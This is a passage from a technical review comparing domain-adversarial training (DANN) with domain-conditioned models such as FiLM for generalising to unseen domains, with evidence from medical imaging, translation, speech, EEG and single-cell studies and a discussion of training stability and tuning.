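Medical images often come with metadata that a conditioning layer could use, such as the scanner's maker and settings. *Benefits of Linear Conditioning for Segmentation using Metadata* (2021) adapts FiLM to segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image. Giving the network the tumour type raised the average Dice score, a measure of overlap between the predicted and true outlines, by 5.1% on spinal cord tumours.

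A tumour's type is relevant to its outline because types differ in appearance and growth. The gain is therefore good evidence that FiLM can exploit useful metadata in medical images, but weak evidence that a model conditioned on the hospital would work at a new one. Tumour type means the same thing at every hospital, but a network cannot learn what a hospital's identity implies about its slides without seeing any of them.

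Results on the lymph-node task in WILDS, the closest to the example of the four hospitals, do not clearly support conditioning either. The transformer that beat ERM on this task did just as well without any context from the new hospital.

### How much does the pretrained network matter?

Changing the pretrained network can have a larger effect than changing the method. In DomainBed's later release, ERM averaged 3.8 points higher with a ResNet-50 than with a ResNet-18 under the same augmentation. That average includes two datasets of digits, which use a separate small network. On the other five datasets, the gain is 5.3 points, from 58.0% to 63.3%. On the same five, CORAL beats ERM by 1.3 points, and marginal transfer learning and DANN differ by 0.3 points.

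Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on unseen domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet. They tested only two network sizes, so this is still a hypothesis. It would explain why comparisons across different networks are so unreliable, because an author who upgrades the network and adds a new loss can easily credit the improvement wrongly to the loss. Yeom and colleagues still used a ResNet-50 in 2026, so their results are comparable with older ones, but the gains may not hold on a stronger network.

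The available evidence on larger networks varies by task. On PACS, Zhu and colleagues' style descriptions helped smaller pretrained networks but not the largest CLIP model. A network that recognises a dog in any style does not need a label identifying the image as a sketch.

Geographic differences have proved harder to remove. For FMoW, Crasto and Rolf fine-tuned a large CLIP network, with 428 million parameters in the whole model. Their ERM model scored 47.6% in the worst region, well above the 39.5% that Yao and colleagues reported for D3G on the same benchmark. A better starting network may therefore improve accuracy more than D3G improved on ERM in the earlier study. Yet the worst region remained almost 20 points below the average, and D3G with coordinates still added 8.2 points, so pretraining had not made domain information redundant.

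None of these experiments combined DANN with a network of that size, and results with ResNets can't show whether adversarial training would harm a large pretrained network less or more. It might do less harm because the network would have more useful features left after training removed some, or more harm because the network has more ways to reveal the domain.

### Has pretraining already covered the unseen domain?

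A large network may also have been pretrained on data from the "unseen" domain. The earlier concern about CLIP and web images of sketches and paintings also applies to satellite data. *CoDEx* (2025) notes that recent foundation models for Earth observation, such as DOFA, train on data covering a significant portion of the globe and can be seen as tools for domain adaptation. If such a model has trained on thousands of unlabelled images of Kenya, then withholding Kenya's labels during fine-tuning is much closer to unsupervised adaptation than to domain generalisation.

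Location encoders raise the same question. GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr images paired with their locations, and one of the four tasks in Crasto and Rolf's study uses Flickr photographs. GeoCLIP's training data may have included some of the test photographs, or others taken at the same places. Even if it did, FiLM still scored below ERM. Concatenation scored about a point above ERM in the worst domain, with or without the domain loss.

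Broad pretraining, whatever its source, helps people who want to use a model, but it makes methods harder to compare. A benchmark cannot measure how well a method handles an unfamiliar domain if pretraining already covered all of the benchmark's domains. Images from a hospital with a new scanner or an unusual stain are a better test, provided they were not public when the pretraining data were collected.

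## How hard is each approach to train and tune?

Conditional models are easier to train than adversarial ones because all their networks are trained to minimise the same loss. Monteiro and colleagues also say they have fewer hyperparameters, but this depends on how one counts. Their design has to run a second network for every prediction. Both kinds of model are hard to tune without data from the new domain.

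### Opposing objectives

When several networks are trained to minimise the same loss, a small enough gradient step on the full training data lowers that loss. DANN has no such guarantee, because its domain classifier is trained to lower the domain loss while its feature extractor is trained to raise it.

A game with two parameters illustrates the problem. Suppose the feature extractor has a single parameter u, the domain classifier has a single parameter w, and the adversarial term is u × w. Training lowers this term through u and raises it through w, and the two balance only at u = w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step is

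u ← u − 0.1w, w ← w + 0.1u.

From (1, 0), the parameters move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). They slowly spiral away from the balance point, and after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start. A lower learning rate slows the spiral, but the parameters still move outwards.

In a real network, the curvature of the losses can also pull the parameters inwards. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats DANN as a game between its three networks and works out when this pull is strong enough for training to converge. Near an equilibrium, let a be the strength of the pull and b the speed of rotation. If b is larger than a, gradient descent converges only with a learning rate below about 2a/(b² − a²). In the paper's three-parameter example, a is 3 and b is about 99, so the limit is about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, but its formula gives a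 tenth of that.) With the same pull and no rotation, any learning rate below 0.67 would work. Gradient descent on a single loss has no rotation, because the loss's matrix of second derivatives is symmetric.

This analysis assumes that training starts close to an equilibrium, which is hard to check in practice. But DANN was also sensitive to the learning rate in experiments. When trained on handwritten digits with Adam, a popular optimiser, it diverged at learning rates above 0.001.

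The domain classifier also has to be about as strong as the feature extractor. Its gradients are a poor guide to how the domains differ if it is too weak, and they nearly vanish if it is almost perfect, as in the earlier example of a 99% prediction. Extra updates can strengthen it, but in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyse a simplified version of DANN near its equilibrium and find that four domain-classifier updates per feature update halve the highest learning rate that guarantees convergence. They also point out that two finite samples from the same high-dimensional distribution can look completely different. A powerful domain classifier might therefore separate the training patches of two hospitals by memorising them, even if the hospitals' features have identical distributions.

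Progress is also hard to monitor. With three hospitals, a domain loss near log 3 may mean that the features are invariant or that the domain classifier hasn't kept up with the feature extractor. The combined objective is also a poor measure of progress, because it falls when the feature extractor improves and rises when the domain classifier improves. A conditional model's joint loss should go down during training, although a low value doesn't guarantee good predictions at a fourth hospital.

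The instability doesn't always appear in final results. In the PACS experiments of Monteiro and colleagues, the adversarial model's 95% confidence intervals averaged ±1.1 points, compared with ±1.3 for the conditional model and ±0.7 for ERM. However, these are oracle results that use the best checkpoint of each run, which can hide large swings during training.

### Counting the settings

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use random search to tune four settings for ERM with a ResNet: learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For DANN, they tune the same four plus six more.

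| Extra setting for DANN | Range |
|---|---|
| Weight on the adversarial loss | 0.01 to 100 |
| Learning rate of the domain classifier | 0.00001 to 0.0003 |
| Weight decay of the domain classifier | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Domain-classifier updates per feature update | 1 to 8 |
| Penalty on the domain classifier's gradients | 0.01 to 10 |
| Adam's first momentum term | 0 or 0.5 |

Testing every combination of a high and a low value for each setting would mean training 16 networks for ERM and 1,024 for DANN. Each method gets 20 random trials per test domain.

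Finding a good adversarial weight could alone use up much of that budget. In the previous comparison on PACS, doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered AlexNet's mean accuracy by 5.6 points. If good weights span only a factor of two, a random draw from DomainBed's range has a 7.5% chance of finding one, and all 20 draws miss about a fifth of the time. The useful range may be wider for a ResNet-50, but a successful draw also needs reasonable values for the other nine settings.

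DANN can be trained with fewer settings than this. Ganin and colleagues used a fixed schedule for the adversarial weight. In *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, Yacouba Kaloga and Ina Kodrasi tuned only the steepness of that schedule, trying four values.

The conditional model adds two loss weights to ERM: λ for the domain-classification loss and ω for the FiLM penalty. It also requires design choices, such as the size of the domain network, which of its layers supplies z, the length of z and where the FiLM layers go. Their placement may not need much tuning, since Perez and colleagues found that a single early FiLM layer did almost as well as four.

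Monteiro and colleagues list many more settings than these two for their conditional model:

| Setting | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 100 | 50 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Adam's first momentum term | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Adam's second momentum term | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Label smoothing | 0.05 | 0.2 |
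| Gradient clipping threshold | 200 | 200 |
| λ | 0.05 | 0.00003 |
| ω | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, and clipping caps the size of each gradient. The list has ten entries, as many as DomainBed's search for DANN. Seven differ between the two datasets, and λ changes by a factor of about 1,700.

Eight of the ten settings are ordinary training options that ERM or DANN could also use. The conditional model therefore adds two settings, compared with six for DANN in DomainBed and as few as one with a fixed schedule. How precisely each setting needs tuning matters more than the number of settings. There is good evidence that accuracy can depend heavily on the adversarial weight. By contrast, setting λ to zero made little difference on PACS. Monteiro and colleagues don't show how accuracy varies with ω.

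They suggest that their adversarial baseline did badly because of its complexity and extra hyperparameters. If so, their comparison partly reflects how hard that baseline was to tune, and a team that tried more hyperparameter settings might find a smaller gap.

### The cost of a second network

DANN needs no more computation than ERM at test time, because a hospital can discard the domain classifier after training. The conditional model must run its domain network on every patch. If that network is as large as the task network, each prediction takes about twice as much computation.

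Other conditional designs avoid most of the extra computation. With Dubey and colleagues' domain prototypes, a hospital computes one average from a batch of patches and reuses it for every later prediction. A z based on location or scanner type needs no second image network.

The compute needed to train DANN depends on how often the domain classifier is updated. Searching for good settings can take far more compute than any single run. DomainBed's first release required training an average of 5,100 networks per algorithm.

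### Tuning without data from the new domain

The table shows how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's choice of selection rule affected average accuracy over the seven datasets in that release.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Selecting models by training-domain validation instead of the oracle lowers ERM's score by 1.9 points and DANN's by 1.8. This suggests that the lack of target data hurts DANN no more than ERM, even though DANN has more settings to tune. Cross-validation hurts DANN more, lowering its score by 7.0 points compared with 5.1 for ERM.

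Most of that difference comes from Rotated MNIST, where each domain contains digits turned by a different angle. DANN scored 97.9% with either of the other rules but 89.1% (standard error 5.5 points) with cross-validation. ERM scored 98.0%. When the unseen angle was 15 degrees, DANN averaged 78.1% (standard error 16.5 points), so at least one run must have failed badly. ERM scored 99.0% on the same digits.

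Settings that suit the four training angles used in cross-validation may not suit the five used to train the final model, or the final run may simply go wrong. A failure this large would probably also lower accuracy on held-out digits from the training angles, so a practitioner could catch it by checking that accuracy before using the model.

Conditional models also lose accuracy without the oracle. Monteiro and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy or by loss on held-out images from the training domains, and compared them with the best checkpoint on the unseen domain. These are the results on PACS:

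| Unseen domain | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by loss | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 80.65% | 83.84% | 86.28% |
| Cartoon | 75.80% | 74.90% | 80.29% |
| Photo | 95.34% | 95.80% | 96.75% |
| Sketch | 71.76% | 72.59% | 77.34% |

On DomainNet, the gap between the checkpoint chosen by accuracy and the oracle was less than one point for every domain. Monteiro and colleagues attribute this to DomainNet's greater variety, since it has five training domains compared with three in PACS. Another possible reason is that accuracy on the PACS training domains is about 95%, which makes it hard to tell a good checkpoint from a slightly worse one.

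The oracle's lead is partly luck, because it takes the highest score from any of the 100 epochs of PACS training. If accuracy varied randomly between epochs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 independent checkpoints would be about 2.5 points above average. Successive checkpoints are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Existing results don't show that conditional models are harder to select than adversarial ones, because nobody seems to have measured both methods' gaps with the same rule. DANN's gap on PACS was only 0.8 points in DomainBed, but DomainBed's oracle considers just the final checkpoint of each run.

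### Remedies for unstable adversarial training

The simplest remedy is to start with a low adversarial weight and increase it during training, as Ganin and colleagues did. *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs*, from November 2026, also applies this schedule to the domain classifier's own loss so that it doesn't overwhelm fracture classification early in training. More elaborate remedies change the optimiser, the domain labels or the adversary. Researchers have tested most of them in domain adaptation, where training uses unlabelled target data, so the gains may not carry over to unseen domains.

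**Better solvers** reduce the outward spiral. Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow curved paths more accurately. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Take a trial step in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradients at the trial point.
3. Return to the starting point and take a step using the average of the old and new gradients.

In the game with u and w, the first trial step goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), and the averaged step ends at (0.995, 0.1). After 100 averaged steps, the parameters are 0.1% further from the balance point than at the start, compared with 64% for gradient descent.

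This method raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% on VisDA, a task that involves adapting a model from computer-generated images to real ones. With f-DAL, a newer adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4% and training needed 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500. Each iteration took less than twice as long, so total training time fell. The solver adds no hyperparameters, but Acuna and colleagues raised the learning rate to take advantage of it.

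**Smoother optimisation** looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most increases the task loss, compute the task gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

Smoothing the task loss alone raised DANN's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points on four pairs of OfficeHome domains with a ResNet-50, and by 0.6 to 5.3 points with a vision transformer. In one test with a related adversarial method, smoothing the adversarial loss lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 51.0%, while smoothing the task loss raised it to 55.7%. Rangwani and colleagues explain that smoothing the adversarial loss makes the domain classifier less accurate, so its gradients no longer reflect the full difference between the domains.

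The method requires an extra gradient computation at every step. It also adds a hyperparameter, ρ, that cannot be chosen automatically. The best value ranged from 0.005 to 0.05 across three datasets.

**Softened domain labels** keep the domain classifier from becoming too confident. With three hospitals, Zhang, Wang and colleagues might train it to give a patch's true hospital a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, instead of 1 and 0. They show that, for two hospitals with labels of 0.8 and 0.2, this is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training on two mixtures, one with 80% of hospital A's distribution and 20% of B's, and the other with those proportions swapped. The mixtures overlap even when the original distributions don't, so a useful gradient can remain. Changing the adversarial weight can't restore a gradient of zero, because the weight only multiplies it.

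Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on domain generalisation. Softened labels raised DANN's accuracy from 86.1% to 87.5% on PACS and from 80.8% to 81.5% on VLCS. ERM scored 87.2% and 77.8%, so softening brought DANN from below ERM to roughly equal with it on PACS. Their ERM results match DomainBed's oracle results, which suggests that these comparisons used test-domain data to select models.

Invariance can be unsuitable for a task even when training is more stable. On RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of cell images from different experimental batches, softened labels raised DANN's accuracy on unseen batches from 19.2% to 21.2%, still below ERM's 29.9%.

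The amount of softening applied to the domain labels is another setting to tune, but a schedule can replace the search. The schedule starts with ordinary labels and gradually moves them towards equal probabilities for all domains, which removes the adversarial signal by the end of training. On PACS, this did as well as or better than a carefully chosen fixed value.

**The label classifier can replace the domain classifier** as the adversary. The method that Kaloga and Kodrasi tested in November 2026 compares domains using the label classifier's predictions. It arranges the predicted probabilities for a batch in a matrix and computes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For two inputs and two classes, the norm is 2 if the predictions are certain and different, about 1.4 if they are certain and identical, and 1 if they are all 50%. Training the feature extractor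 reduces the difference between the norms of the source and target batches, while training the label classifier increases it. These two networks still have opposing objectives, but there is no third network to keep in balance.

They tested the method on recognising emotions in speech and tuned every model using only source data. The table shows the average change in recall on the target recordings, relative to no adaptation.

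| Method | Between English datasets | Between languages |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | −0.1 points | −8.2 points |
| DANN variant that also uses class predictions | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| No separate domain classifier | +7.3 points | +5.0 points |

DANN made recognition worse in 10 of the 12 tests between languages, by as much as 25.6 points, while the new method made it worse in four. The new method needs unlabelled recordings from the target language, so these results don't show whether it would help with a language that was absent from training.

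Some minimax methods train smoothly without special treatment. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses an adversary that adjusts a set of weights. In a test that adapted from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, the gradients of both the model and the adversary shrank steadily at every learning rate tried, up to 0.1. The test covers only one fairly easy task, but it suggests that the difficulty of training depends on the kind of adversary as well as on the minimax objective.

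## What do comparisons in fairness, translation and speech show?

Researchers in fairness, translation and speech have compared models trained to ignore the domain with models that use it. Adversarial training, which hides the domain from the model, often does badly in these comparisons, most clearly when label frequencies differ sharply between domains. But most of these studies test on domains that also appeared in training. In the few that test on new domains, models given domain information have no clear advantage over ordinary models.

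### When colour gives away the class

In fairness research, the domain is often a group of people, and researchers worry that a model will use group membership to predict the label. Wang and colleagues built a simple version of this problem from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They converted part of the 50,000 training pictures to greyscale, so that five classes were 95% colour and the other five were 95% greyscale. The test set contained every test picture in both versions. The model had therefore seen both domains in training, but whether a test picture was in colour no longer helped predict its class.

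The skew reduced accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the skewed data scored 89.0% on the colour test pictures, while the same network trained only on greyscale pictures scored 93.0%.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Oversampling of rare class–domain combinations | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion loss | 83.8% |
| Adversarial, variant of gradient reversal | 84.1% |
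| Joint class-and-domain classifier | 90.3% |
| One head per domain, using the correct head | 88.9% |
| One head per domain, summing the scores | 92.0% |

The joint classifier has 20 outputs, one for each combination of class and domain. At test time, it divides each probability by the frequency of that combination in training. Suppose cars are mostly in colour and frogs mostly in greyscale. A picture gets a probability of 0.6 for "colour car" and 0.1 for "colour frog". Colour cars make up 9.5% of the training pictures and colour frogs 0.5%, so the corrected scores are about 6 and 20, and the prediction changes to frog. Without the correction, accuracy was only 87.3%, so knowing the domain did not help by itself. The correction assumes that all combinations are equally common at test time, which was true here by design.

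The best method has two ten-class heads on shared features, and each training image updates only the head for its own domain. The colour head learns to favour the mostly-colour classes. If it learned the class frequencies perfectly, they alone would raise the score of a mostly-colour class by log 19, or about 2.9, relative to a mostly-greyscale class. The greyscale head would favour the mostly-greyscale classes by the same amount, so the two effects would cancel when the heads' scores are added.

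This is good evidence that domain labels can be useful in training, but it does little to show that conditioning a prediction on the domain helps. The summed score uses both heads in the same way for pictures from every domain. Picking the correct head does condition the prediction on the domain, but it barely improved on ordinary training. Wang and colleagues did not test FiLM.

### Why adversarial training confused the classes

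Features that record only the correct class still reveal the domain, as they do when hospitals have different tumour rates. Here, such features would identify the domain of 95% of the training pictures. Adversarial training can hide the domain only by blurring the difference between the mostly-colour and mostly-greyscale classes. If the features were perfectly invariant, the lower bound under label shift implies that a classifier would be wrong on at least 45% of pictures with the training skew. The actual adversarial models were far from invariant, which may be why they lost only four or five points.

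Wang and colleagues compare this to a bank that wants to ignore an applicant's gender. The bank needs the applicant's job history to assess the loan, but an applicant whose history includes "nurse" is probably a woman.

Adversarial training made the predictions more dependent on colour than ordinary training did. For each class, Wang and colleagues divided the pictures assigned to it into colour and greyscale, and measured how far the larger share exceeded one half. The average was 0.074 for ordinary training, about 0.1 (a 60:40 split) for both adversarial methods, and 0.004 for the summed heads.

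The ranking was the same when pictures of similar classes from ImageNet replaced the greyscale pictures. Ordinary training scored 79.4%, the adversarial methods 74.1% and 73.1%, and the summed heads 83.5%.

The next comparison used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise attributes such as smiling, and the domain is the person's gender. Again, both domains were in the training data. The score is mean average precision, weighted so that men and women with an attribute count equally. Adversarial training scored 71.9, ordinary training 74.7 and the summed heads 76.3. The heads always helped when at least 80% of the people with an attribute were of one gender. Using only the head for the person's own gender scored 73.8, below ordinary training.

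Oversampling, which neither hides the domain nor conditions on it, scored highest on real photographs, at 77.6. It did worse than ordinary training on the ImageNet version, because the oversampled network overfitted to the few rare pictures it saw repeatedly.

### Predicting the domain is different from conditioning on it

Studies of translation and speech often compare gradient reversal with multi-task learning, in which the network predicts the domain as a second task. The two methods can use the same network architecture. In the notation used for DANN, gradient reversal trains the features to minimise T − αD, while multi-task learning trains them to minimise T + αD.

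Multi-task learning trains features to reveal the domain, but nothing makes the rest of the network use that information, and the domain classifier is discarded after training. A conditioning layer feeds z directly into the prediction, and z can come from outside the input. Comparing the two signs of the domain loss therefore tests whether features should reveal the domain, and only indirectly tests whether conditioning works. Monteiro's model combines a domain loss with conditioning.

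Pryzant, Britz and Le (2017), in *Effective Domain Mixing for Neural Machine Translation*, made this comparison for translation from English into three languages. They trained each model on a pair of domains and tested it on the same two, leaving unseen domains to future work. Their third method adds a tag such as "domain=subtitles" to the start of each target sentence. The model has to predict the tag from the source sentence before it translates, and the tag can then influence the words that follow. This is closer to conditioning on a domain inferred from the input.

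The table shows BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Language and domain | Ordinary | Domain classifier | Adversarial | Predicted tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, scientific papers | 33.9 | 35.0 | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| Japanese, subtitles | 14.3 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| French, parliament | 38.3 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 39.1 |
| French, subtitles | 27.9 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 25.3 |
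| Chinese, news | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| Chinese, TED talks | 6.7 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

On average, the domain classifier gained 1.1 points over ordinary training, the tag gained 0.3 and the adversary lost 0.8. The adversary did worst on Japanese. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that formal and casual Japanese differ so much in grammar that forcing their representations to match destroyed some of the meaning. They also report that the adversarial model tended to get stuck in poor solutions during training. The adversary helped on Chinese, where the domains were almost as far apart by their measure, so distance between domains can't be the whole explanation.

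For Japanese, separate models for scientific papers and subtitles scored 38.9 and 16.9, well above every model trained on mixed domains, whichever method it used.

These methods became standard baselines, and *Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation with Word-Level Adaptive Layer-wise Domain Mixing* (2019) also tries training one half of each embedding in one direction and the other half in the other. The original ranking was not reproduced in Pham, Crego and Yvon's *Revisiting Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, which tested all three methods again on English–French translation with a newer architecture and six domains. The study also includes models that are given the true domain, either as a tag on the source sentence or through adapters, which are small extra layers for each domain. Unlike the earlier study, it also tests on a new domain, news.

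| Method | Six familiar domains, mean BLEU | News, relative to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4 | – |
| Domain classifier | 43.4 | −0.9 |
| Adversarial | 47.5 | −0.2 |
| Predicted tag | 49.7 | −0.1 |
| Source tag | 50.1 | −1.7 |
| Adapters, trained jointly | 51.9 | −1.3 |

This time the adversary does better than the domain classifier, but both do worse than ordinary training. The largest gap is on translations of the Koran, which supplied only 3% of the training sentences. The ordinary model scored 77.5 there, the adversary 73.4 and the domain classifier 62.4. The advantage of one sign over the other in the first study therefore depended on the data and architecture.

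The models that receive the true domain did best on familiar text and worst on news. News has no tag or adapter of its own, so Pham and colleagues gave each news sentence the label of the training domain whose language model gave it the highest probability, which was evidently a poor substitute. When they gave sentences from familiar domains a random label, the score fell by 13.4 points with source tags and 18.6 with adapters. Dubey and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested wrong prototypes.

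A neutral label limits the damage on unseen domains but does not improve translation. In *Investigating the potential of Sparse Mixtures-of-Experts for multi-domain neural machine translation* (2024), models given the tag "generic" for text from unseen domains averaged 78.5 on COMET, another measure of translation quality, compared with 78.7 for the same network without tags.

### Speakers

In speech recognition, each speaker can count as a domain. In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) trained a recogniser on 81.5 hours of speech from 283 people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. They attached a speaker classifier after the second, eighth or fifteenth of 17 layers, and either added or reversed its gradient.

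Neither predicting the speaker nor adversarial training made much difference. On the test set, the ordinary model got 5.9% of words wrong, the models that predicted the speaker 5.7% to 5.9%, and the adversarial models 5.6% to 5.8%. On the development set, both methods did slightly worse than the ordinary model, which got 9.7% wrong. The aim was to generalise to new speakers, so the test speakers were probably new, though the paper does not state this outright.

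The ordinary network may already remove most of the speaker information that an adversary would. When Adi and colleagues trained new classifiers to identify the speaker from its features, accuracy was lower for deeper layers. They suggest that training a network to keep speaker information and training it to remove that information both act as mild regularisation, which would explain how opposite objectives could have the same small effect.

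The network was harder to train with gradient reversal than with multi-task learning. Reversing the gradient from the start could make it diverge, so Adi and colleagues first trained the recogniser alone, then the speaker classifier alone, and finally both together. Multi-task learning worked equally well without this procedure.

### Hospital sites

Medical studies are closer to the example of the fourth hospital. In *Adversarially-regularized mixed effects deep learning (ARMED) models improve interpretability, performance, and generalization*, Nguyen and Montillo (2022) predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within two years. They trained on clinical data from 20 sites and also tested on 34 new ones.

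One of their networks receives the site as an extra input. For a patient from a new site, a second classifier estimates, as probabilities, how much the patient's data resemble those from each training site, and the network receives these probabilities instead. As in Monteiro's model, the domain information for a new site comes from the input alone. The scores are AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops the disease than to one who does not.

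| Model | Training sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| Site as input | 0.866 | 0.796 |
| Adversarial | 0.811 | 0.723 |

Adversarial training did clearly worse than ordinary training at the new sites, where its 95% confidence interval lies below the ordinary model's. Conditioning on the site made no clear difference. This is probably the result in this section most relevant to a new hospital, and it favours ordinary training.

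The adversary did partly work. Nguyen and Montillo added five fake measurements that were related to the site and the diagnosis but had no medical meaning. Three of them ranked among the ten most influential inputs in both the ordinary and the site-input models, but only one did in the adversarial model. Ignoring such clues is valuable, but here the adversary seems to have removed useful information as well.

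Their simulations show when each approach works well. The task was to tell two interlocking spirals apart, with the points divided into ten clusters in place of hospitals. When half the clusters had their labels swapped, as in the reversed-label problem from the theory, the model with the cluster as input reached 67.1% accuracy, while the ordinary model scored 52.3% and the adversarial one 49.5%, close to guessing. When the clusters differed only in the size of the spirals, the model with the extra input did worse, scoring 67.6% compared with 76.4% for the ordinary model and 75.3% for the adversarial one.

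Adversarial training did better than both alternatives on another task, diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. Nguyen and Montillo chose 12 sites where patients scanned on one manufacturer's machines were more likely to have the disease. On new scans from those same sites, AUROC was 0.823 for the adversarial model, 0.703 for the ordinary model and 0.654 for the model given the site as input. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, but the result is a reason not to assume that adversarial training always fails when disease rates differ between sites.

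Some information about a scan, such as the tumour type in the earlier segmentation study, means the same thing at a new site. *Spatial Feature-wise Linear Modulation (SpFiLM) for Contrast Agent-Aware Brain Parcellation* (2026) uses FiLM to condition a network on whether the patient received a contrast agent before the scan, as recorded with the scan.

### Signals from different people

Brain signals vary so much between people that researchers often treat each person as a domain. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of work on electrical recordings from the scalp, lists several methods that use an adversary to remove the person's identity. Recent conditional designs instead use some separate weights for each person.

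Klein, Minakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Subject Dependency in EEG Decoding with Subject-Specific Low-Rank Adapters*, add a correction for each person to a layer's shared weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which keeps the number of extra parameters low. On a task of decoding imagined movements, the adapted model did better than both a model that ignored identity and separate models for each person. But the network must be given the person's identity, and it has no correction for someone new.

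In *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders*, Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave each person a separate encoder, followed by a shared classifier. This separated the classes better within each person's data but made the model harder to apply directly to new people. The researchers conclude that a new user needs a short calibration session and a way to choose among the existing encoders. Neither this study nor the previous one includes a comparison with adversarial training.

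*Disentangled Adversarial Autoencoder for Subject-Invariant Physiological Feature Extraction* (2020) compares the two ideas on new people. Han, Özdenizci and colleagues predicted four states of stress or relaxation from wrist sensors, leaving out each of 20 people in turn. Their baseline is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the signal into a few features and a decoder reconstructs the signal from them. A separate classifier predicts the state from the features.

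In the conditional version, the decoder also receives the person's identity, which reduces the need to encode it in the features. Conditioning therefore gently encourages invariance here, which is a different use from FiLM in a classifier. The encoder and classifier never receive the identity, so they can be used for anyone.

Across six classifiers, the conditional decoder improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points over the baseline, and adding an adversary improved it by another 1.0 to 2.1 points. With a small neural network as the classifier, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 72.9% and then to 75.0%. The reason for these gains is less clear, because Han and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the person from the baseline's features only 7.8% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. Both methods therefore apparently had little identity information to remove, at least of the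 kind a linear classifier can find.

### Batches of single cells

Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells have to combine data from different laboratories, machines and even species. They call the unwanted differences between these sources batch effects. They often correct for them with a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives the batch label for the same reason that Han's decoder receives the person's identity. Adding an adversary should remove any remaining batch effects.

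Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, found that adversarial training can merge unrelated cell types. The cause is again a difference in class frequencies. When a cell type is rarer in one species than in the other, matching the two distributions forces it to overlap with other types. In pancreas data, the conditional autoencoder alone kept immune cells apart from acinar cells, which produce digestive enzymes, but stronger adversarial training increasingly mixed the two.

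GLUE, an established adversarial method, tries to prevent this by giving less weight to cells from unbalanced groups. It still mixed cell types, perhaps because it has to estimate the groups first and sometimes gets them wrong. *LeCellModel* (2026) describes an adversary that receives the cell type and so removes batch effects only within each type, much like C-DANN. But the paper reports no experiments with that version.

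The conditional autoencoder, by contrast, kept the cell types separate but left too much of the difference between species or technologies in place. Hrovatin and colleagues got better results by replacing the adversary with a loss that compares each cell only with its own predicted counterpart in the other system, which does not push different cell types to overlap. They also allowed the features to form several clusters instead of one. The study is strong evidence about what adversarial matching can destroy, but it does not test prediction on a new batch, because all the batches were available during training and the goal was a common map of the cells.

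## Can one model keep both shared and domain-specific features?

One network can hold both features that every domain shares and features that suit only some domains, and several designs do this. In the comparisons that isolate the benefit, combining the two kinds usually adds at most one or two percentage points of accuracy. Larger gains tend to come from other changes made at the same time, such as a different optimiser, training procedure or pretrained network.

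The hospital example shows why a model might combine both kinds of feature. Suppose hospital A's stain makes the edges of nuclei sharp, while the stains at B and C blur them. DANN discourages the network from using sharp edges because they reveal the hospital, even though they would help at a fourth hospital with a stain like A's. But a network that can use every hospital-specific detail may rely on ones that are uninformative at the fourth hospital.

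### One mask per domain

*Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance* (Chattopadhyay, Balaji and Hoffman, 2020) gives each training domain its own mask, which holds one probability for each feature of a shared network. During training on a patch from hospital A, each feature stays on with the probability in A's mask and is otherwise set to zero. A feature with a high probability in every mask is shared, and one with a high probability only in A's mask is specific to A. In FiLM's terms, a mask is a set of scales between 0 and 1, chosen by domain, with no offsets.

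The masks and the network train together on the task loss plus a penalty on overlap. For two domains with masks m and m′, the penalty is

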